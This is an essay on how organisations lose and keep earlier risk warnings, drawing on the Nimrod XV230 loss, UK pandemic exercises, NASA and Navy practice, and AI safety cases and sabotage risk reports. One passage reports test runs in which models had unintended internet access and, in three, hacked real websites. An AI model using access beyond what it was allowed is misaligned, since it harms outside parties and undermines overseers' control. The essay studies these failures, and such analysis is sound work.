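On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a pipe carrying very hot air in a compartment with no system for putting out fires. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

People in the air force knew much of what they needed to know about this hazard. In 1988, fuel couplings on the Nimrods were leaking about 30 times a year. Crews had also found that a relief valve could spill fuel during refuelling, and that the fuel could run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through joints further aft. Haddon-Cave thought this was the most likely source of the fire. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that, if he was right,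 nothing on the aircraft had broken.

New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and the ministry assigned the Nimrod's to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in it.

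| According to the safety case | In fact |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment had neither kind of equipment |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 aircraft on operations had a leak every fortnight |

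Haddon-Cave traced these errors to a belief, shared by every organisation involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. NASA's managers had taken similar comfort from safe landings before the Columbia accident. Yet the air force had already lost three Nimrods, one after a fire that nobody could put out. The organisations preparing the safety case thought they were only documenting something everyone knew. Their verdict was no evidence that the aircraft was safe if they would have reached the same one about a dangerous aircraft.

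The one useful warning in the safety case was that about 40% of its hazards were still open, including the hazard that destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed it off anyway, during a PowerPoint presentation.

On the retrieval test, this was mostly a failure to pass knowledge on, or to ask for it. The people who wrote the safety case could have learned about the leaks and the hot pipe from the crews and mechanics at Kinloss. Officials did receive an earlier, broader warning in 1998, when a review team reported that the Nimrod force was short of staff and losing experience, but they dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then went through years of cuts and reorganisation, which *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the accident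 review, lists among the significant causes of the accident.

The finished document was worse than no record of the hazard, because an engineer who consulted it in 2005 would have read about fire protection that did not exist and might have stopped investigating. The full version was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site, so few people could have consulted it anyway.

Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have prevented the accident, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He wanted the ministry to continue using safety cases but write them itself, with help from crews and mechanics, keep them short and rename them "Risk Cases". The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave (2009) in *Nimrod Review*.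 The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority still finds that many safety cases collect evidence without an argument connecting it.

Much of this criticism was available before BAE Systems finished the work. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which began reporting in 2001, heard that railway companies hired consultants to write bureaucratic safety cases, and that auditors checked the paperwork without asking whether the cases were any good.

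### Safety cases for AI

Most public safety cases for AI are templates or sketches. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at GovAI and AISI, shows how a developer could argue that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable hacking risk. The developer describes the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for each, specifies the test conditions and links the results to the main claim. AISI has also planned sketches for models more advanced than today's, with a focus on loss of control.

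Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a working safety case that any major developer has published. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with two critical reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. The company gave Claude Opus 4.6 much the same rating, then rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August 2026 it raised the rating to "low". Someone who joins Anthropic next year can follow that judgement over ten months and see the reasons at each step.

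The August report also sets out the misalignment argument as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without some sign of it in their reasoning or behaviour. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. Recording this shows later staff which claim to check first. For example, part of the evidence for it is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, so staff would know to re-examine it if Anthropic adopted an architecture like Astra's, which reportedly does more of its thinking without text.

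A clearly stated argument can still be weak. METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. thezvi complained that in several places the August report concedes an objection but does not adjust its conclusion to account for it.

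### Defeaters and indicators

Safety engineers record such objections as defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an example safety case, listing the part of the argument each one threatens, its severity and whether it is still open. One open defeater is that nobody has explained where the main claim's target of 1 in 10,000 came from or how confident anyone should be in it.

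That example builds on an earlier inability case by Google DeepMind and reviews the defeaters, or objections, that came with it. Many would have defeated an argument based on inability alone. They matter less in the new case, which relies mainly on safeguards meant to work even if the model turns out to be capable. In reviewing the old objections, the authors had to explain why each mattered more or less than before, as the retrieval test requires.

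*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, or objection to a safety case. The record includes the reason for raising or dismissing the objection and the assumption behind that judgement, so that reviewers can reconsider the judgement if circumstances change. This is especially useful for dismissed objections, which an author might otherwise delete.

A record of assumptions still helps only if somebody rereads it. Researchers have therefore proposed dynamic safety cases, which tie claims to regular measurements called safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold. If a measurement crosses it, the people responsible must reopen the case and either show that the claim still holds or restrict the system. Fuel leaks would have been an obvious indicator for the Nimrod. The assumed rate was one leak in a million flying hours, so a few leaks in a single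 year should have been enough to reopen its safety case, but the ministry was not monitoring the trend.

### An assumption that expires

For example, suppose an AI developer claims in March 2026 that its model cannot break into a company's computer network unaided. Its testers give the model a simulated network and a basic set of tools, and stop each attempt after four hours. All 40 attempts fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 40 failures would be (1 − p)^40, which is below 5% for any p above about 7%. The developer had decided before the tests that it could accept a rate below 10%, so it releases the model.

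The argument rests on the assumption that attackers will have no better tools and no more time than the testers had. A reviewer raises this as a defeater. The developer dismisses it because the best public tools in March made no difference, and records that reason.

In October somebody publishes a free program that saves a model's progress and lets it retry a step that failed. Suppose the break-in takes ten steps, and the model has a 60% chance of completing each one on any given try. Its chance of completing all ten is

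no retries: 0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

one retry per step: (1 − 0.4²)^10 ≈ 17%

two retries per step: (1 − 0.4³)^10 ≈ 52%

The model hasn't changed since March, and the March results are still accurate, but the assumption about tools no longer holds. The assumption about time also fails if the retries take the model past four hours. Similarly, in real tests, AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent may use changes which tasks it can solve, and even how fast AI seems to be improving.

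In a live safety case, the assumption about tools would have an indicator. For example, staff could run ten attempts each month with the best tools available and reopen the case if any succeeded. With one retry per step, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds, so staff would probably reopen the case in the first month. Without the new program, a lucky success would make them reopen it unnecessarily in about 6% of months.

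Suppose the developer is also preparing a successor, and staff copy the March safety case and change the model's name. They run the test again with the March tools and the four-hour limit. The successor is slightly better and completes each step 65% of the time, but without retries it still has a 58% chance of failing all 40 attempts. With one retry per step, it would succeed in breaking in on 27% of attempts.

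| | Safety case copied from March | Live safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Latest evidence | 40 new failures with the March tools | A successful break-in with the October tools |
| Objection that better tools might help | Dismissed, for the reason given in March | Open again, because that reason no longer holds |
| Status of the claim | Supported | Under review |

The copied case looks well maintained because its test results are new. A reader could find the problem only by checking the date on the reason for dismissing the objection, or by asking why the testers used seven-month-old tools.

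### Bias and paperwork

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Safety engineer Nancy Leveson, one of the critics Habli, Alexander and Hawkins discuss, has suggested that safety cases may do harm even leaving aside their cost. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, for example, reassured people who might otherwise have inspected the plane.

One reply, from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, is that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed, as a list of open defeaters does. Kelly also warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody skilled enough to challenge one. METR's review of the February report suggests that outsiders can provide that challenge, at least when a developer gives them access and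 lets them publish an unfavourable verdict.

None of this helps much with hazards that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's misalignment argument covers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. thezvi objected that showing why each is unlikely is little evidence about dangers missing from the list, because Anthropic had designed its defences with those eight in mind. The Nimrod's safety case also missed the danger from the relief valve, and an indicator can't measure a hazard that the safety case leaves out.

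The complaint about paperwork also applies to AI. Haddon-Cave wrote that contractors sometimes padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* is mostly an attempt to work out how one section of it fits together. But outsiders need much of that detail to find mistakes. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, suggested keeping the safety case itself short and having it point to the details. A newcomer could then read the argument in an hour and look up only the evidence they doubted.

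Habli and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence about what safety cases achieve in any industry. Haddon-Cave still called them "invaluable" eleven years after the Nimrod accident, but that is one expert's opinion. His study of the Nimrod safety case can't settle the question either, because he did it only because an aircraft was lost.

### Has anyone reopened an AI safety case?

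No AI developer appears to have publicly described reopening a safety case because an indicator crossed a threshold. Anthropic updates its risk assessments between reports, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section for these updates. A review prompted by a new model is useful, but it may come months after an outside change such as a better tool.

The nearest example is in the chemical and biological weapons section of the August report, where Anthropic revised its own February rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology had been off for eleven months on some of its contractors' chats. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people were involved, and the filters had skipped their chats because of an "internal use" label. This gap is probably why Anthropic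 revised the rating. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the old judgement as well as issuing a new one, since anyone who looks up the February report can now learn that it was too optimistic. But the assumption about the filters was apparently already false in February, rather than expiring later, and no indicator had alerted anyone.

Anthropic discovered another false assumption after the incidents at OpenAI. It searched its past tests and found 141,006 runs in which a model had unintended internet access, including three in which the model hacked real websites. A daily count of internet connections from test environments, with a threshold of zero, would probably have revealed the problem much sooner.

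## How do governments and policy bodies lose earlier risk analyses?

Anthropic found its false assumption about internet access by searching its own past tests. A government official looking for an old risk analysis may have to search the files of a defunct department that served ministers from another party. Scholars of public administration call the loss of such knowledge institutional amnesia. The term means much the same as organisational forgetting, and both include forgetting on purpose.

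### Why reformed bureaucracies forget

Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, argued that public bodies were losing their memories just as computers let them store more than ever. He described four ways this happens: officials never record a decision, they record it but lose the record, they keep the record where nobody can reach it quickly, or they can reach it easily but don't think to look. The invented manager who never clicked the link to the security memo is an example of the fourth.

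Pollitt blamed four changes in how governments work. They reorganised more often, and new managers wanted to show they were doing something new. One hospital chief executive proudly told him she had removed all but one of the existing directors within 18 months. Governments also moved their records from paper to computers, often without deciding what to keep. Fewer officials stayed for a whole career. And proponents of management fashions such as re-engineering taught that an organisation's past was irrelevant.

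A European Commission official said the Commission had plenty of archived evaluations of its earlier programmes, but staff had no time to read them. The official added that ambitious colleagues moved on roughly every three years, and some did not know the archives existed.

Pollitt relied on examples like this one, and said that nobody had done the research needed to tell how widespread the problem was. Later researchers have questioned, in a post on the LSE website and elsewhere, whether memory is declining at all. The evidence shows that governments forget, but not that they forget more than they used to. Stark (2024), in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, accepts that memory is strong in some policy areas, where it has become part of how officials talk and think.

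Stark had earlier studied what happened to the lessons of four public inquiries into floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Australia and the SARS outbreak in Ontario. He drew on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public sector leaders, according to *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. The interviewees most often blamed staff turnover and restructuring for the forgotten lessons. Some reforms also got lost in complicated planning law, and some politicians found it useful to forget.

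Central departments forgot fastest because officials advancing in their careers soon moved on. Specialist agencies remembered best because their experts stayed and saw preserving institutional memory as part of their job. After the Australian bushfires, an independent monitor checked whether the government was keeping its promises, which the study credits with preventing some forgetting. But all four cases began with a disaster, so the study leaves out warnings that officials quietly remembered and acted on.

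### How much should a government forget?

Stark also argues that some forgetting is useful. New officials who don't know how their predecessors did things may find better ways. People who move between departments take what they know with them, so the new department gains some of the knowledge the old one loses. After a disaster, a public inquiry can let people put a painful failure behind them.

He thinks nobody can put a number on the right amount of forgetting. Governments should drop bad practices but remember why they failed, or someone will propose them again as new ideas. This is a good rule for risk analyses too. A department can drop a habit, which is the useful kind of forgetting, without losing the reasons for or against it.

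Britain has better data on staff turnover in government than on how much departments forget. The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (2019) found that several departments, including the Treasury, lost a quarter of their staff each year. At that rate, if departures were spread evenly, about 42% of a team would remain after three years. But the Treasury's welfare policy team had changed almost entirely in that time. If 5% of the team remained, it had lost about 63% of its members each year.

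More recently, turnover across the civil service fell from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% in 2024/25, according to the Institute for Government. Most of the fall came from fewer moves between departments, possibly because of recruitment freezes. The figures exclude moves within departments, which may have increased. Turnover at the Department of Health and Social Care was much higher in 2022/23, at over 50%, as staff who had arrived during the pandemic left for other jobs. The department therefore lost many people whose experience it would need in another pandemic.

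### Elections, records and inquiries

Governments lose staff and reorganise, as firms do, but they also change at elections. By convention, ministers in a new British government cannot see the papers of a previous government of another party, so they depend on civil servants to remember earlier work. In the United States, the National Archives takes custody of a president's records when the president leaves office. Federal agencies keep their own files, but new White House staff start with few of their predecessors' files. These rules protect confidential advice and preserve the record for historians, but they also give new governments less access to what their predecessors knew.

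A new government may also close teams whose work it doesn't want. Allott (2025) describes Kathy Melling's last evening on a cross-government policy team in Britain's Department of Health. The coalition government that took office in 2010 was disbanding the team as part of its spending cuts, and Melling had spent weeks archiving the team's material.

Governments have an advantage over most firms because a public inquiry can force officials to hand over documents and testify under oath, and then publish its findings. We know much more about why Britain was unprepared for Covid-19 than about any lapse at an AI developer.

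### Britain's pandemic exercises

In February 2016 British health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 follow-up actions, which the Department of Health was responsible for assigning to people but never did, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024.

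In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One lesson was that participants had relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans, and needed a central place to find plans and guidance.

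A committee of ministers met in February 2017 to discuss pandemic flu. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody there mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus. The committee agreed on further work, and officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to oversee the response to the exercise. The committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

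| Where the request came from | What it was | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise Alice | A briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak | Not completed |
| Exercise Alice | A comparison of quarantine with self-isolation | Not completed; the department had put its work on quarantine in East Asia on hold |
| Ministers' meeting, February 2017 | Considering whether non-essential workers should stay at home | Missing from the board's work plan two months later |
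| The board's work plan | Plans to expand health and social care in an emergency | Incomplete |
| The board's work plan | A draft pandemic bill and plans for managing excess deaths | Bill drafted; some of the work on deaths done |

By June 2020, the UK had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. The Inquiry named a lack of institutional memory as one cause of inaction, along with competing demands on staff, bureaucracy and too little openness.

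The retrieval test separates some of these cases. The actions from Exercise Alice are the clearest example of failure to capture, because nobody had the job of carrying them out. People outside the department could not have found them either. England's Local Government Association did not learn about the exercise until autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

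Cygnus was better known. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, knew about the exercise and the board, and told the Inquiry, "I found that reassuring." He assumed that a body with staff and a plan was doing the work, much as people at NASA had been reassured by the number of reforms since Challenger. Pausing that work to prepare for a no-deal Brexit was a deliberate choice, closer to overruling the warning than to forgetting it.

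That choice is easier to defend than it now looks, because the exit had a fixed date and nobody knew when a pandemic would come. Ministers also told the Inquiry that preparing for the exit had left Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. But the Cabinet Office official Roger Hargreaves counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced his department to rearrange its priorities, or roughly two a year, so work postponed until a quiet period may never resume. The Cygnus programme was running late even before planning for the exit intensified.

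The exercises did not predict everything Britain would need. Alice involved a small coronavirus outbreak. Cygnus involved an influenza pandemic, but it began too late in the outbreak to test whether the government could stop the virus spreading. No exercise covered mass testing or a lockdown. The Inquiry thought that somebody should have considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The warnings the exercises did give were sound, and earlier exercises had given several of them. An exercise during the 2003 SARS outbreak had already identified contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes as important.

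The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every exercise and an action plan within six, and keep all of these documents in one online archive. It also recommended that governments tell their legislatures at least every three years which recommendations they had accepted or rejected. These measures would let outsiders see whether anyone had responded to an old warning.

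Britain has adopted part of this. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, replaced a plan from 2011 and used early findings from a new national exercise, Pegasus, whose full report was not due until winter 2026. The government has also promised to record its progress on a public dashboard. However, Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that the government had passed over an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, which the Inquiry's chair had called her most important recommendation. Without such a body, the government will mostly check its own progress, as it did after Cygnus.

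### Losing the people who could explain the reports

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on new technologies. The office wrote about 750 reports, including one in 1985 that examined research on artificial intelligence. After Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, they stopped funding the office, and it closed in 1995. They argued that it was slow and duplicated the work of other bodies, and that Congress should cut its own spending before cutting spending elsewhere.

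Congress debated the closure openly, and almost all of the written analysis survives in reports that universities still host online. But the staff who could have updated the reports, or told a new member which ones mattered to a vote, had to find other jobs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002, and Congress spent years rebuilding an ability it had once had.

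### The 2023 order on AI

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI began with a short risk analysis. It warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, put people out of work, stifle competition and threaten national security. It also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued a new order giving officials 180 days to write a new action plan (Federal Register, 2025). He also ordered them to review everything that agencies had done under the old order, according to the fuller text reproduced by CustomsMobile. In this review, which came after the revocation, officials were to look for actions that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI,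 which is a different question from whether the risks were real.

The revocation is best described as overruling the 2023 analysis rather than losing it, since the analysis is still on the government's own publishing site. The new administration justified its decision by saying that the old rules burdened innovation. That argument concerns the burden of the precautions and does not address the claims about danger.

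Some of the concern returned in June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order seeks a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's first section says that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". The 2023 order had already named national security as a risk in its opening lines, though "new" is fair if it refers to what the models of 2026 can do. Ending the reporting requirement also deprived the government of test results that would have helped it see how the danger had grown.

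### New names and missing pages

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models for dangers involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

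Both governments explained what they now wanted, but they dropped the earlier concern about bias in AI systems from the institutes' work without arguing that such bias had turned out to be harmless. Most of the testing expertise probably survived, because the organisations did. Renaming an institute is much less damaging than closing it, although old links and searches for "AI safety" may no longer lead newcomers to the right office.

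Removing a page leaves readers with even less information. In 2025 WIRED reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had taken down several blog posts about AI published under its previous chair, Lina Khan, including one about the risk of AI harming consumers. The commission did not publicly explain why. The Internet Archive has copies, but readers have to know that a post existed to look for it there. This is closer to suppression than the other changes, though the agency's staff may still have the text, and agencies also delete old posts for routine reasons. By contrast, when the White House website is replaced after an election, the National Archives keeps a public copy of the old site.

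### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term the way an existing law defines AI. The term therefore covers even a simple program that makes predictions or recommendations. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in nearly every field.

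The order could make some analyses harder to find, although it deletes none. Suppose an agency has 25 documents about AI that surpasses people, all using the word "superintelligence". Over the next year it publishes 475 documents about ordinary AI and uses the new term in each. A search that treats the two spellings alike will return 500 documents, and only 5% of them will be about AI that surpasses people. Someone who searches for "artificial intelligence" may miss everything the agency wrote after the order.

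A careful searcher can work around this for now, because the government writes the term as two capitalised words and the industry usually writes it as one. The order also does not apply to statutes, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions remain for the moment. That could change, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

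Agencies have not been consistent either. Giella found that a State Department page called one project an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term, so federal and state documents on the same risk may now use different words.

The White House said that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence", and that the new name better captures their promise. Those reasons address whether the old name is still accurate, but not the problem of using one term for both a spam filter and a machine that could outwit its makers. Many warnings about AI depend on distinguishing between the two.

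### What carries memory between governments

A government is less likely to lose an analysis that it shares with other countries. After the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, about 30 countries backed the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The first full edition points out what had changed since the interim version, so readers can follow how the experts' view of a risk developed.

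However, the report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so it has no list of actions to check in a later edition. A new minister could learn from it that experts were worried about biological weapons in 2024, but not that the minister's own department had promised to act on this.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. The joint statement from Paris, in February 2025, which the United States and Britain did not sign, praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments but did not list who had kept them. Outsiders, including METR, tracked which companies had published a framework. The host country also changes each time, and the title has changed from a "safety" summit at Bletchley to an "action" summit in Paris and an "impact" summit in New Delhi in 2026. A new host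 has reasons to choose its own theme, and there is no permanent secretariat to bring up the old one.

### The right to change course

Elected governments are entitled to drop their predecessors' priorities. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so voters knew about the plan. If a new government had to rebut every old analysis before acting, officials who disliked the election result could delay its decisions indefinitely. Pollitt himself points out that public bodies often keep procedures that no longer work.

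In American law, the change-in-position doctrine requires agencies to give reasons when they change a policy. It doesn't bind the president, who can revoke an earlier order without explaining why. Congress didn't have to justify to a court its decision to close the Office of Technology Assessment either.

But an election settles only some parts of a risk analysis. Voters can reasonably choose a government that considers delay more harmful or judges some losses differently, but their votes don't change the chance of harm. If officials in 2023 thought that a model might help someone build a weapon, the inauguration didn't change how likely that was.

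A new government can therefore keep the old estimate of a danger and still decide to accept the danger. Recording that decision would take a paragraph and would show later officials that somebody had weighed the risk. It would also be politically awkward, since few ministers want to put in writing that they knew about a danger and accepted it.

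## Which practices inside a lab keep earlier warnings in use?

A record of why an AI lab accepted a risk helps later only if something prompts people to read it. The lab can make its warnings searchable, have staff rehearse them, build them into its software, or decide in advance what should trigger a review of them. Engineers in other fields have used all four approaches for decades.

### NASA's lessons database

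NASA has kept an online database of lessons from its projects since 1994. Staff write up what they learned from a success or failure, then their centre and headquarters check the entry in turn. Managers of later projects are supposed to search the database for relevant lessons.

After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft, Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed the agency's programme and project managers. Its report, *NASA* (2002), found that 27% had not known NASA's lessons-learned database existed, and that 58% thought NASA's systems did not give them the right lessons at the right time. Managers mostly learned from project reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues.

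Part of the problem was the time it took to search. The database held more than 900 lessons, and one official said it took about two weeks to go through them. For a lab that releases a model every two months, that is about a quarter of the time between releases. Some managers were also reluctant to share failures because they feared looking bad.

NASA agreed with most of the auditors' advice and made the database easier to search. Ten years later, its inspector general surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched since 2005. The resulting *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) reports that 16 had used the database, but only 6 called it useful. One manager who had found nothing useful added, "we were able to say that we had checked this box".

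NASA's rules had weakened in the meantime. In 2002, managers had to report at each major milestone how far they had applied earlier lessons. The 2007 rules did not explicitly require them to use the database, and called for them to archive their own lessons only at the end of a project, when the manager who started it might have left long before. Only 10 of the 28 managers knew they were supposed to contribute.

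Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Over three years, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed 5. (Some of Glenn's money paid for work that served the whole agency.)

The audits measured how often managers used the database, but they don't show that low use led anyone to repeat a mistake. A manager who heard about an old failure from a colleague had no need to look it up. NASA still describes the database as its main way to collect and share lessons.

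Research on other organisations doesn't settle whether databases work. *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover* (Galan, 2023) reviews studies of how organisations try to keep what departing staff know, and finds conflicting results on whether computer-based tools do better than other methods. One study in the review suggests that firms with high turnover in stable markets should rely on documents, and firms with low turnover in fast-changing markets should rely on personal contact. AI labs seem to have both high turnover and fast change, so neither recommendation fits them well.

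No AI lab appears to have published figures on how often its staff consult old risk analyses. A lab that wanted to measure the use of these analyses should count the decisions they affected. NASA counted searches, which don't measure whether anyone applied what they found.

### Returning to the Thresher every year

The US Navy relies much more on repetition. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told a congressional committee that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, spray shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, as many as they could without delaying the vessel. They found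 14% of those substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in total.

Within two months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it return to the surface. Without signed records showing that the work on those parts met the requirements, the Navy does not certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Separate offices set the technical rules, manage the budget and schedule, and carry out the audits. Before sea trials, the official who approves certification must discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions.

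Every year, staff at Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's engineering organisation, attend mandatory training on the loss of the submarine Thresher. They watch a video about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. The Navy's training also covers the Challenger accident. The Thresher anniversary ceremonies continue, and in April 2026 one Navy office put a 3D-printed model of the submarine in its main display case, according to DVIDS's *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (2026).

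The Navy has lost far fewer submarines outside combat since SUBSAFE began. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 this way, or one every three years. Over the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certification. If losses had continued at the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about one in 43,000. NAVSEA (2025) reported that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

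Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but submarines and their missions also changed after 1963, and the Navy had no comparison fleet without SUBSAFE. No one can distinguish the effect of the yearly training from the effects of the audits or the separate offices.

The programme did drift by the mid-1980s, when audits and a senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and standards that people had begun to treat as goals. NASA had declined in a similar way before the Columbia accident, but the Navy caught the problem through its own reviews before it lost a submarine. Certification also depends on honest records. A metallurgist at a steel supplier falsified test results for 32 years on parts meant for 30 Navy submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

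No AI lab has publicly described anything like the Navy's yearly training on one failure. Such training would have to be frequent, because if a lab replaced a quarter of its staff each year, only about a third of its current staff would have attended a session held four years earlier. A lab would also find it harder to choose one failure to teach, as the Navy does with the Thresher. Sullivan stressed that SUBSAFE does not dilute its focus, whereas a lab has to worry about dangers as different as bioweapons and models that flatter their users.

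### Old incidents in nuclear plants and data centres

Nuclear operators learned to share information about incidents after failing to do so. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and nobody was hurt. An engineer at its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in writing that this mistake could uncover the core at higher power. The company still hadn't sent its customers new instructions in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and part of the core melted.

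Later that year the American industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its staff study incidents at nuclear plants, send the important ones, with recommendations, to every operator, and visit each plant to check what it has done about them. NASA's database had no equivalent of those visits. Nuclear plants also brief workers on relevant incidents just before a risky job, so workers don't have to search for them.

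Even this system can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The industry had known for years that boric acid corrodes steel. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded that the commission, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

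Large software companies rehearse their incidents too. In a Google exercise called Wheel of Misfortune, one engineer plays the person on call while a colleague describes a failure, often a real past outage, step by step. Google also disrupts its own systems on purpose to see how staff respond. Most of the evidence that these exercises work comes from the companies themselves. Engineers who rehearse last year's outage may also be no better prepared for a new kind of failure.

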